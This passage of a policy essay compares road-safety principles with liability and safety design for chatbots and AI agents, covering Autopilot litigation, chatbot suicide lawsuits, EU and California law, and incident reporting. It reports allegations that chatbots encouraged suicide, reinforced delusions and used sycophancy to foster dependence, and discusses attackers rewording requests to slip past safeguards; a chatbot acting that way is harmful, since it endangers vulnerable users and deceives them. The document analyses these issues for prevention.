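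The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They base the limit on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million and cut Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. A limit based on the full $129 million would be $387 million and would have no effect. Under the attorneys general's reading, McGee's fault would therefore reduce Tesla's punitive damages as well as the compensation it owes.

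Even if the verdict stands, it does not require Tesla to change its cars. NHTSA, not the jury, pushed the company into the Autopilot recall. The threat of large awards may still influence design, but companies can limit what the public learns by settling. Tesla settled another fatal Autopilot case in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Legislators can also limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance. A Florida bill to do so stalled in March 2026, though its sponsor could bring it back.

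### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance for cars that the government has authorized as self-driving. While such a car drives itself, the "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but is not driving, commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. The company behind the self-driving system answers to a regulator, which can fine it, order it to correct a fault or withdraw the authorization.

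The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters other than the driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts. The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed after a takeover request runs out. Someone who sleeps through the request can therefore become responsible for a car that is still driving itself.

The Act provides for this mistake. The person must have enough time to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond, for instance by stopping. Someone who is asleep may be to blame, but their failure to respond should not lead to a crash.

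Drivers of partly automated cars get no immunity, so people need to know which kind of car they have. The Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Using a name such as "Full Self-Driving" for a supervised system would be an obvious test case for this offence.

Under a separate law from 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. A pedestrian does not need to prove that the software was defective, but a victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment.

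The British rules do more than American courts have so far to make the designer responsible in advance. But a company faces only regulatory penalties for driving that could have sent a human driver to prison, though it can commit a crime by misleading the regulator about safety. The government also does not plan to have the system fully in operation until the second half of 2027.

### Is a chatbot a product?

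In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, alleging that the app's design had contributed to his death. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out liability for harmful speech.

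In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the design was defective or had caused the death.

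The distinction between design and ideas has shaped later cases. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that plaintiffs increasingly focus their complaints on safeguards, default settings and marketing, while defendants try to make the dispute about speech. According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts have begun to examine whether a feature works like a traditional product part or safety mechanism. This lets them consider foreseeable misuse and alternative designs without deciding whether all software is a product.

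This works well for the missing question in the paracetamol example, because a rule about asking for units is plainly a design choice. It is harder to apply to a sycophantic answer, because the harmful design is difficult to separate from the harmful words.

No jury decided whether Character.AI was defective. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, which *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* mentions. A settlement sets no precedent, and other judges need not follow Conway's ruling. But in November 2025, Character.AI had already stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits and pressure from politicians and parents probably contributed to that change.

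### OpenAI's misuse defence

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of safety.

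In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm at least partly to the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and banned people from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work.

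The most important word in OpenAI's list is "unforeseeable". A teenager who ignores an age rule breaks the terms, but any company with a popular free product can expect many teenagers to do so. It can also expect some users to be in crisis. By October 2025, OpenAI was estimating how many users showed signs of crisis each week, although the court will have to consider what the company knew before the death. The terms also give OpenAI little protection against a minor's family, since minors in California can generally cancel their contracts.

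OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the family must show that the design was a substantial factor in the death. A history of distress makes that harder to prove, but not impossible. A jury could accept part of each side's case and divide responsibility.

The Raine case is now part of a much larger proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a judge had coordinated 13 lawsuits. All allege that GPT-4o was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In July, lawyers told the court that the number of lawsuits, then about two dozen, could soon double, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team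 of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These steps are procedural and leave the misuse defence undecided.

OpenAI has a different defence where a user deliberately harmed others. In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI answers that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence may succeed even if OpenAI's defence in the Raine case fails, because it is much easier to foresee that a few of a billion users will be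 violent than to identify one of them in time.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as deceiving parents and other users by telling them its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and encouraged or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy to make people dependent and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

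OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures may be accurate and still reveal little about the few teenagers who use it for hours.

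The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. They do not have to prove that one design choice caused one person's death, so a user's own mistakes help the defence less than in the Raine case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, names New Mexico's case against Meta as the model. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety, and a judge later added $567 million in other relief.

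A deception case may not lead to a safer design, because a company can stop deceiving people by describing the danger more honestly instead of making its product safer. The trials of chatbot warnings suggest that honest disclaimers prevent few mistakes. However, the states are asking the courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as financial penalties, and Iowa criticizes missing restrictions as well as missing warnings in its petition, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). If the courts grant such orders, the suits could change the design for every user in those states.

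Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also attacked a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird said the attorneys general refused to accept that. Their disagreement resembles the one between Allsop and Vision Zero's supporters, but a court does not have to settle it to apply consumer-protection law.

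Florida also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A court there may therefore have to examine ChatGPT's design directly. Texas followed in October with consumer-protection claims (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). None of these allegations has been proven yet.

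### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to plan for user error before they sell them. Providers must assess the dangers of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use of a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. They must first remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, so they may not simply warn users about a danger they could have designed out. They must then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training.

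The Act's requirements on overreliance are weaker. Providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Organizations that use the system must appoint competent people to oversee it. Awareness alone may achieve little, since some drivers in Victor's experiment knew the car's limits and still crashed. A provider could meet its duty with a strongly worded warning in the manual, unless regulators also insist on design changes under the rules on foreseeable misuse.

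High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and some policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, although the Act requires its provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the provider's stated purpose. Software sold to calculate children's doses could count as a medical device, and so as high-risk. A general chatbot whose terms exclude medical advice usually does not, however often parents ask it about doses. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse therefore usually doesn't cover those questions, even though they are one of the most foreseeable forms of misuse.

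The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to fine a provider for breaching them even if no one has been hurt. An injured person will have to seek compensation under liability law, because the Act does not provide it.

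### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries must put a new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The harm can include medically recognized damage to mental health.

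A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introduction says this can include misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration or when children use the product in ways that can be expected of them. It adds that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms, so a clause telling people to use a chatbot at their own risk would not protect the developer from such a claim.

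The directive treats an injured user and an injured bystander differently. If an adult leaves out the unit and takes a wrong dose, a court can reduce or refuse compensation because of the adult's own fault. If a parent makes the same mistake and gives the wrong dose to a child, the parent is a third party, and the company must compensate the child in full for the harm that the defect helped cause. National law may let the company recover some of the money from the parent. In the earlier example of $1 million in harm and a 30 percent share for the company, the child could claim the whole million from the company.

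Whether a wrong answer counts as a defect is less clear. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive also excludes mere information from its definition of a product. A chatbot company could argue that the dose its chatbot gave is information, like the newspaper's advice. A claimant could answer that software calculated the dose, and that the software was defective because it failed to ask for the unit.

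The directive also makes complex cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Like American product liability, these rules apply after harm, but they shift more of the cost to the developer. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to address a predictable mistake than they would if the user's fault always reduced the damages.

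### California's companion-chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not customer-service bots or some video game characters. A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis service.

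When a company knows a user is a minor, the law also requires it to take measures against sexually explicit material and to remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Few teenagers will see that reminder if average use is under 15 minutes a day, though the heaviest users might. The knowledge requirement creates another gap, since a company may have weaker duties towards a child whose age it has failed to discover.

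Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a reason to install the safeguards before someone is harmed, and makes it easier to show what they should have done. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts can show whether the referral procedure is being used, but not whether anyone got help.

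The law shifts a small, well-defined part of the responsibility to the designer. It would not require a chatbot to ask for the unit of a child's weight, and it does not specify how well the crisis procedure must work in a long conversation. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was partly at fault.

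## Which road-safety principles carry over to AI?

Vision Zero gives designers six principles for preventing harm, whereas courts mostly deal with harm after it happens. The principles are: people will make mistakes, preventing serious harm takes priority over preventing minor harm, limits are based on what people can tolerate, safeguards overlap, designers are ultimately responsible, and every serious failure leads to an investigation and a redesign. Most of these work for AI, but the third, which is used to set speed limits, has no known equivalent for a conversation.

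### Mistakes are certain

The principle of designing for expected user error carries over almost unchanged. Drivers stop monitoring partly automated cars, and chatbot users leave out facts and accept wrong answers. The machines also make mistakes, so Lie and colleagues want a road system that allows for both human and machine failure.

Dobbe arrives at the same principle from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole systems, not just in faulty parts. Dobbe takes from Nancy Leveson, the field's pioneer, the lesson that operators' environment produces their errors, so preventing errors means changing the environment. People also tend to have sensible reasons for not following a designer's instructions, such as a lack of time. Somebody who uses a chatbot to save an hour is unlikely to spend that hour checking the answer. A company that tells users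 to check everything can describe almost any harm as user error, even though it could have predicted that they wouldn't check.

AI users' mistakes change faster than drivers' mistakes. Drivers have misjudged gaps in traffic for a century, but people may stop checking a chatbot's arithmetic within weeks of an update that makes it more reliable. A study of last year's users could therefore miss the mistakes that matter now.

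### Serious harm comes before minor harm

For cars, the principle needs adjusting so that a failure counts as serious if it could easily have killed someone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting any children, but that fault deserved more attention than a hundred minor collisions. Passengers in driverless cars may also refuse to tolerate harmless crashes, which would push companies to do more than Vision Zero requires.

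A chatbot company can likewise work on preventing wrong medicine doses before wrong film recommendations. But it needs a broader definition of serious harm than death and lasting injury, because a mistake about money can also ruin someone's life. Dobbe describes how Dutch authorities, which had used a risk-classification system (not a chatbot), wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and the scandal led to divorces and suicides.

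Small errors can also add up in a way that dented bumpers do not. If a chatbot gives 10 million people slightly wrong tax advice and each loses $20, the total loss is $200 million, although nobody suffers serious harm. Under the road-safety principle, this error would rank near the bottom. The principle is a good guide to which failures to fix first, but a company with that many users should also track the total cost of minor errors.

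### Is there a safe speed for a conversation?

Automated cars obey the same physics as other cars, so the limits based on human tolerance apply to them directly. Rizzi and Strandroth, in *Road Safety Analysis*, explain that these limits come from risk curves, which show how the chance of injury rises with impact speed. The curves are sensitive to poor data. If researchers misjudge impact speeds by 25 percent, a speed that seems to carry a 10 percent risk of injury can carry a risk of more than 20 percent.

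No such curve is known for psychological harm. Impact speed works as a basis for limits because engineers can measure it, road authorities can influence it, and higher speeds reliably do more damage. Companies can measure and limit the time people spend with a chatbot, but more time does not reliably do more damage. One bad reply to a person in crisis may do more harm than a hundred hours of homework help. The four-week ChatGPT trial does not establish a safe number of minutes, because participants chose how long to talk. California's three-hour break reminder for children resembles a speed limit, but no injury curve supports that interval.

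AI users also differ more in ways that a company cannot see. At 40 km/h, pedestrians over 60 are almost twice as likely to be seriously injured as pedestrians in general, and a road authority can allow for that near a care home. But a chatbot often cannot tell which of its users is close to a mental breakdown.

The tolerance principle therefore does not yet carry over to conversations, but designers can still protect people without knowing the threshold. Rizzi and Strandroth point out that barriers and airbags prevent severe injuries whatever caused the crash. The closest equivalent for a chatbot may be an easy way to reach a person, who can help someone in distress whether or not the chatbot contributed to the distress.

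### Reversibility and access rights for agents

AI agents are easier to limit. One possible threshold is whether the user can reverse what the agent did. Dobbe cites Leveson's principle of error tolerance, under which operators must be able to see reversible errors before the consequences become unacceptable. An undo button is therefore useful only if

time to notice + time to act ≤ time during which undo works

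This resembles the calculation of a car's stopping distance. These invented examples assume that the user acts immediately after noticing:

| What the agent did | User notices after | Undo works for | Can the user recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file | 3 days | 30 days | Yes |
| Ordered an unwanted subscription | 25 days, on a card statement | 14 days | No |
| Sent a private photo to the wrong person | 1 minute | No time at all | No |

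The subscription would be recoverable if the company sent a clear receipt on the first day. But how easily an action can be reversed does not determine how much harm it does. Nobody can take back a birthday greeting, yet it is usually harmless. Switching off somebody's heating in winter could kill them, even though anyone can switch it on again.

Restricting an agent's access can limit how much harm an error does. If an agent can spend $30 a day and its user checks the account once a week, a misunderstanding can cost at most $210 before the user has a chance to notice it. An agent with access to a whole $20,000 savings account could lose all of it. People differ in how much they can afford to lose, much as they differ in how hard a blow they can survive, so users should be able to lower the spending cap.

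Assessing permissions one at a time can underestimate the danger. An agent can leak private mail if it can both read the mail and send or publish information, but not if it can do only one of these. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that, under the worst conditions, will lead to a loss. By that definition, the combination of permissions is a hazard even before the agent makes a mistake. The tolerance principle therefore carries over to agents as a limit on the largest loss they can cause, provided that designers assess permissions together.

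### Overlapping safeguards

Overlapping safeguards work for automated cars for the same reasons as for ordinary ones, and Uber's test car in Tempe showed what can happen without them. They also work for chatbots and agents, but only if each safeguard catches mistakes the others miss. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human testers added little to the automatic reviewer.

Rizzi and Strandroth describe a good way to choose additional safeguards. They want road authorities to build more 2+1 roads and to study, case by case, the deaths that the design does not prevent. An AI company could collect the mistakes that its existing safeguards did not prevent and test each proposed safeguard on those alone. A spending cap may do well on such a test because it does not depend on the model's understanding.

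### Who counts as the designer?

The company behind a driverless car designs the driving system as well as the car, so there is a stronger case for holding it ultimately responsible than there was for a road authority. The driver of a partly automated car keeps some duties, but the carmaker still has to act when drivers predictably fail to carry them out.

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) defend a similar view of chatbots. They treat a chatbot companion as a fictional character that the user and the software create together, and compare it with characters in novels and video games. A novelist cannot change a story that somebody is already reading, whereas game developers can monitor play and release updates, though players find ways around their rules. A chatbot company controls the story less than a game developer does, but it chooses the character's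 initial personality and can block topics, monitor conversations and update the product. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the company is morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even if it cannot fully control what the chatbot writes.

This argument is convincing for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. It is less convincing for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can neither update the copies nor see how people use them. Such a developer is more like the novelist, and more of the responsibility should pass to the firm that builds the model into a product. The argument could also reward a company for monitoring less, since it would then foresee fewer problems. The duty should therefore depend on what a company could reasonably find out without reading everyone's private messages.

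Chatbots are updated often, so a company has to check that its safeguards work each time it replaces the model. A median barrier that passes inspection in March will be much the same in April, but a chatbot may be running on a different model by then.

### One product, countless purposes

In the blog post *Chatbots*, Snover argues that a safe general-purpose chatbot is impossible. A safety analysis starts by defining a system's goals and the losses it must avoid. A general chatbot's goal is to answer whatever people ask, so the list of possible losses is endless and developers can only address them one at a time. Snover would instead build single-purpose chatbots. Software for a banking chatbot could block every question and answer that wasn't about banking, which would leave only ordinary bugs to fix.

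A reader objected in the comments that even a banking chatbot needs broad knowledge, because explaining why a bank refused a loan may involve credit law, the economy and the customer's debts. Restricting a chatbot to banking would therefore exclude few topics.

Designers can make a system safer without listing all its uses. Road designers do not have to anticipate every journey, because they can limit the crash forces that cause harm. A median barrier works the same way for a commuter and an ambulance. Similarly, a cap on losses limits the damage an AI agent can do, whatever its task. Harm from conversations has no common measure that designers can limit in this way, so a general chatbot needs specific rules for its most dangerous uses, and its safety in other uses will be harder to judge.

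Dobbe offers a method for working out those rules. Anything that controls a process, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes safety, the ability to act, a way of observing the situation, and an adequate model of how the process works. In the paracetamol example, the chatbot can act by giving or withholding a dose. But it cannot observe the child's weight, and its model of the situation has the weight in the wrong unit, kilograms. Identifying the missing observation leads directly to the remedy of asking for the unit.

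Dobbe concedes that it would be naive to expect such methods to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible. The methods also give power to whoever draws up the analysis, so Dobbe wants vulnerable people to take part in it. Dobbe distrusts low probabilities as proof of safety, but a company with a billion users needs to know how often each hazard occurs to decide which to fix first. Dobbe also illustrates the method with accidents that had already happened, which does not show that designers using it would have foreseen those accidents, or that AI systems built this way do less harm.

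### How Sweden investigates fatal crashes

The Swedish road authority has investigated fatal crashes since 1997, separately from the police. According to SOU's *Olycksregister och djupstudier på transportområdet* (2014), a government inquiry report, an investigator learns of a crash from the police or an automatic text message. The investigator then visits the site and records details such as the length of skid marks and the distance to fixed objects.

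The police examine the vehicle for technical faults that might clear the driver of responsibility. The road authority's investigator also examines it, but to find out why somebody died, and so checks how the car deformed and whether the belts and airbags worked. The autopsy and witness statements help explain the injuries and what the driver did. At the time of the inquiry, there were about 400 cases a year, including suicides and deaths from illness at the wheel. About 10 to 15 percent needed a deeper investigation, for example with the carmaker when an airbag had not gone off.

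Somebody then has to act on the findings. The Swedish Transport Administration's *It must not happen again!* (2010) describes a procedure called OLA, in which road authorities, carmakers, transport companies and others discuss the facts and propose solutions. They are not supposed to look for scapegoats. Each participant signs a plan for what it will do, and the administration publishes the plans. These commitments partly make up for Vision Zero's vagueness about who must act, although an organization can sign up for something it had already planned.

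The Swedish Transport Administration's *Data Collection* reports that the investigations often lead to immediate changes, such as a new guardrail or the removal of rocks and trees. The investigations also showed that alcohol or drugs had affected about a quarter of the drivers, which encouraged the use of alcohol interlocks.

In 2005, however, the road traffic inspectorate found that the authority had not properly worked out which data it needed or how it would use the results. A later review found much improvement but still no evaluation of how much the investigations helped reduce deaths. The evidence is therefore better for the barriers that investigators recommend than for investigating every death.

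Rizzi and Strandroth argue that a single crash of a new kind can justify changes across the whole road system. Designers may have even more reason to investigate a single AI failure, because the fault that harmed one person may already be in every copy of the same software.

### Reporting crashes and AI incidents

Under the current US rules, set out in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For cars designed to drive themselves, the five-day deadline also covers crashes that require a tow truck, and companies must report many less serious ones monthly. NHTSA expects reports of about 5,400 crashes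 a year involving these cars and 3,700 involving partly automated ones.

Crash data can lead to a redesign within months. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's automated cars after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. By 20 August, the agency had received a recall covering 223 vehicles, whose software could change lanes without leaving a safe distance (dates from The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). A national regulator can also notice problems that several companies share. In July, the head of NHTSA told the industry to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

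The American data have a serious gap because companies do not have to report in a standard way how far their cars drive. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location. When the institute tried to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, it excluded 25 percent of the records it examined, for instance because a human was driving or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78 percent of the rest as less severe than the crashes people normally report to the police, leaving about 165 of every 1,000 records. IIHS also objected that companies could redact their whole description of a crash. After considering public comments, NHTSA kept the rules unchanged.

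AI companies have reporting duties too, under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models:

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline | Must they report total use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, automated cars | Crashes above a set severity | 5 days for the more serious ones | No |
| EU, high-risk AI | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death | No |
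| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures somebody, and a few other events | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |

The reporting duty for high-risk AI depends on rules that the EU has postponed. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine and a child died, the EU's rules for general-purpose models could require a report, but SB 53 would not, even if the same error killed 30 children in 30 homes.

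Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how much people use a product. Suppose one company reports 20 serious dosing errors in 40 million answers about doses, and another reports five in one million. The second company's chatbot has ten times the reported rate of serious dosing errors. The total number of weekly users is not enough to calculate this rate, because it includes people who never asked about doses.

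AI incidents are also harder to detect and investigate. A car records that its airbag went off, but a chatbot company may never learn that a child became ill after someone followed the chatbot's advice. Sweden found many of its injured cyclists through hospitals, and hospitals and poison helplines could ask patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice. Swedish investigators can visit a crash site, but investigating a chatbot failure requires the conversation and the exact version of the model, which a private company holds and may delete or replace. The principle of investigating every serious failure carries over to AI, but investigators need a legal right to that evidence.

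### Users who intend harm

Road safety has dealt with deliberate harm mainly in the form of suicide. *Accident or suicide* (Andersson and Sokolowski, 2022) cites an early estimate that suicides made up about 5 percent of Swedish road deaths between 1997 and 2002. Official statistics now list them separately. That makes sense for measuring accidents, but an AI company could misuse the distinction to drop a death from its safety record by classifying it as intentional. A person in a suicidal crisis still needs protection, and Sweden's third statement of responsibility covers people who break the rules on purpose. Companies should count these deaths separately but still investigate them and report them publicly.

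Users who want to hurt other people pose a different problem from users who make mistakes. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within 16 hours, as Snover recounts, a coordinated group had taught it to post neo-Nazi propaganda. These users were acting deliberately, so forgiving design features such as clarifying questions and easy second attempts would only have helped them.

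Attackers also look for the holes in a set of safeguards, while honest mistakes occur without regard to them. Suppose the safeguards miss one harmful request in 1,000. If an attacker tries 1,000 different wordings and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A miss rate that would be very good for accidents thus gives a determined attacker a better than even chance of success. Companies need security measures against these attackers, such as limiting attempts and closing accounts. Forgiving design can't replace these measures, though restricting what an agent can do reduces the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

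### Adults who want advice or company

Defenders of road restrictions usually answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the restrictions protect other people. This argument works for most rules on automated cars. It works less well for restrictions on chatbots when an adult asks for medical advice or companionship, because the user bears most of the risk.

Some of these users are not mistaken about anything. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customized ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend. She did not believe he was real, but said "the effects that he has on my life are real". Repeatedly reminding her that the chatbot was software would not correct any mistake. Refusing to give advice can also do harm, especially to somebody who cannot afford a doctor.

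Seat belt reminders mostly help people do what they already want, which suggests a test for AI safeguards. Asking a parent for the unit of a child's weight passes, since hardly any parent wants the wrong dose, but refusing all questions about medicine fails. A chatbot could also let adults set their own limits, such as no conversations after midnight, and make them wait a day before loosening those limits. Somebody who sees no problem with talking all night could leave the limit off.

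The case for restricting the company is stronger. Voinea and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to blur the boundary between fiction and reality. A rule against companies encouraging dependence would prevent them from exploiting adults' loneliness while leaving adults free to choose an artificial companion. Stronger intervention is easier to justify for children and for anyone in immediate danger.

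### What a standard would require

No regulator has adopted the following standard. It is an inference from the principles that survive the comparison with AI:

1. The developer lists the mistakes users are likely to make and tests the product with real people. For a chatbot that gives doses, some testers would enter a weight without a unit.
2. It ranks failures by the worst harm they could easily cause, including financial ruin and lasting psychological injury, and separately tracks the total cost of minor errors.
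3. An agent has a cap on the losses it can cause without approval, and the user can undo its actions for longer than most people take to notice an error.
4. Every dangerous use has at least one safeguard that does not rely on a language model's judgement, such as a fixed maximum dose. The developer measures how many mistakes get past all the safeguards together.
5. One named company is responsible for each safeguard, even when several companies supply the product.
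6. After a death or lasting injury, the company preserves the conversation and the model version for an independent investigator. It then publishes what it will change and by when.
7. Companies report how often people use the product for each dangerous purpose, and count intentional harm separately.
8. Adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves, but the company may not encourage dependence.

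Testing would be the most expensive part. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chatbot mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 weights entered without a unit, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Software can run that many simulated conversations for every new model. But simulated patients did much better than real people in the trial by Bean and colleagues, so the developer would also need human testers. A trial with 300 people and no failures would only show the rate was below about one in 100. It would be reasonable to require a new human trial when an update changes how the chatbot asks or answers dangerous questions, and only automatic tests for other updates.

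Regulators would have to start with provisional limits for emotional harm and revise them as investigations produced better evidence. Road-safety specialists likewise started with Tingvall and Haworth's maximum speeds and later revised them.
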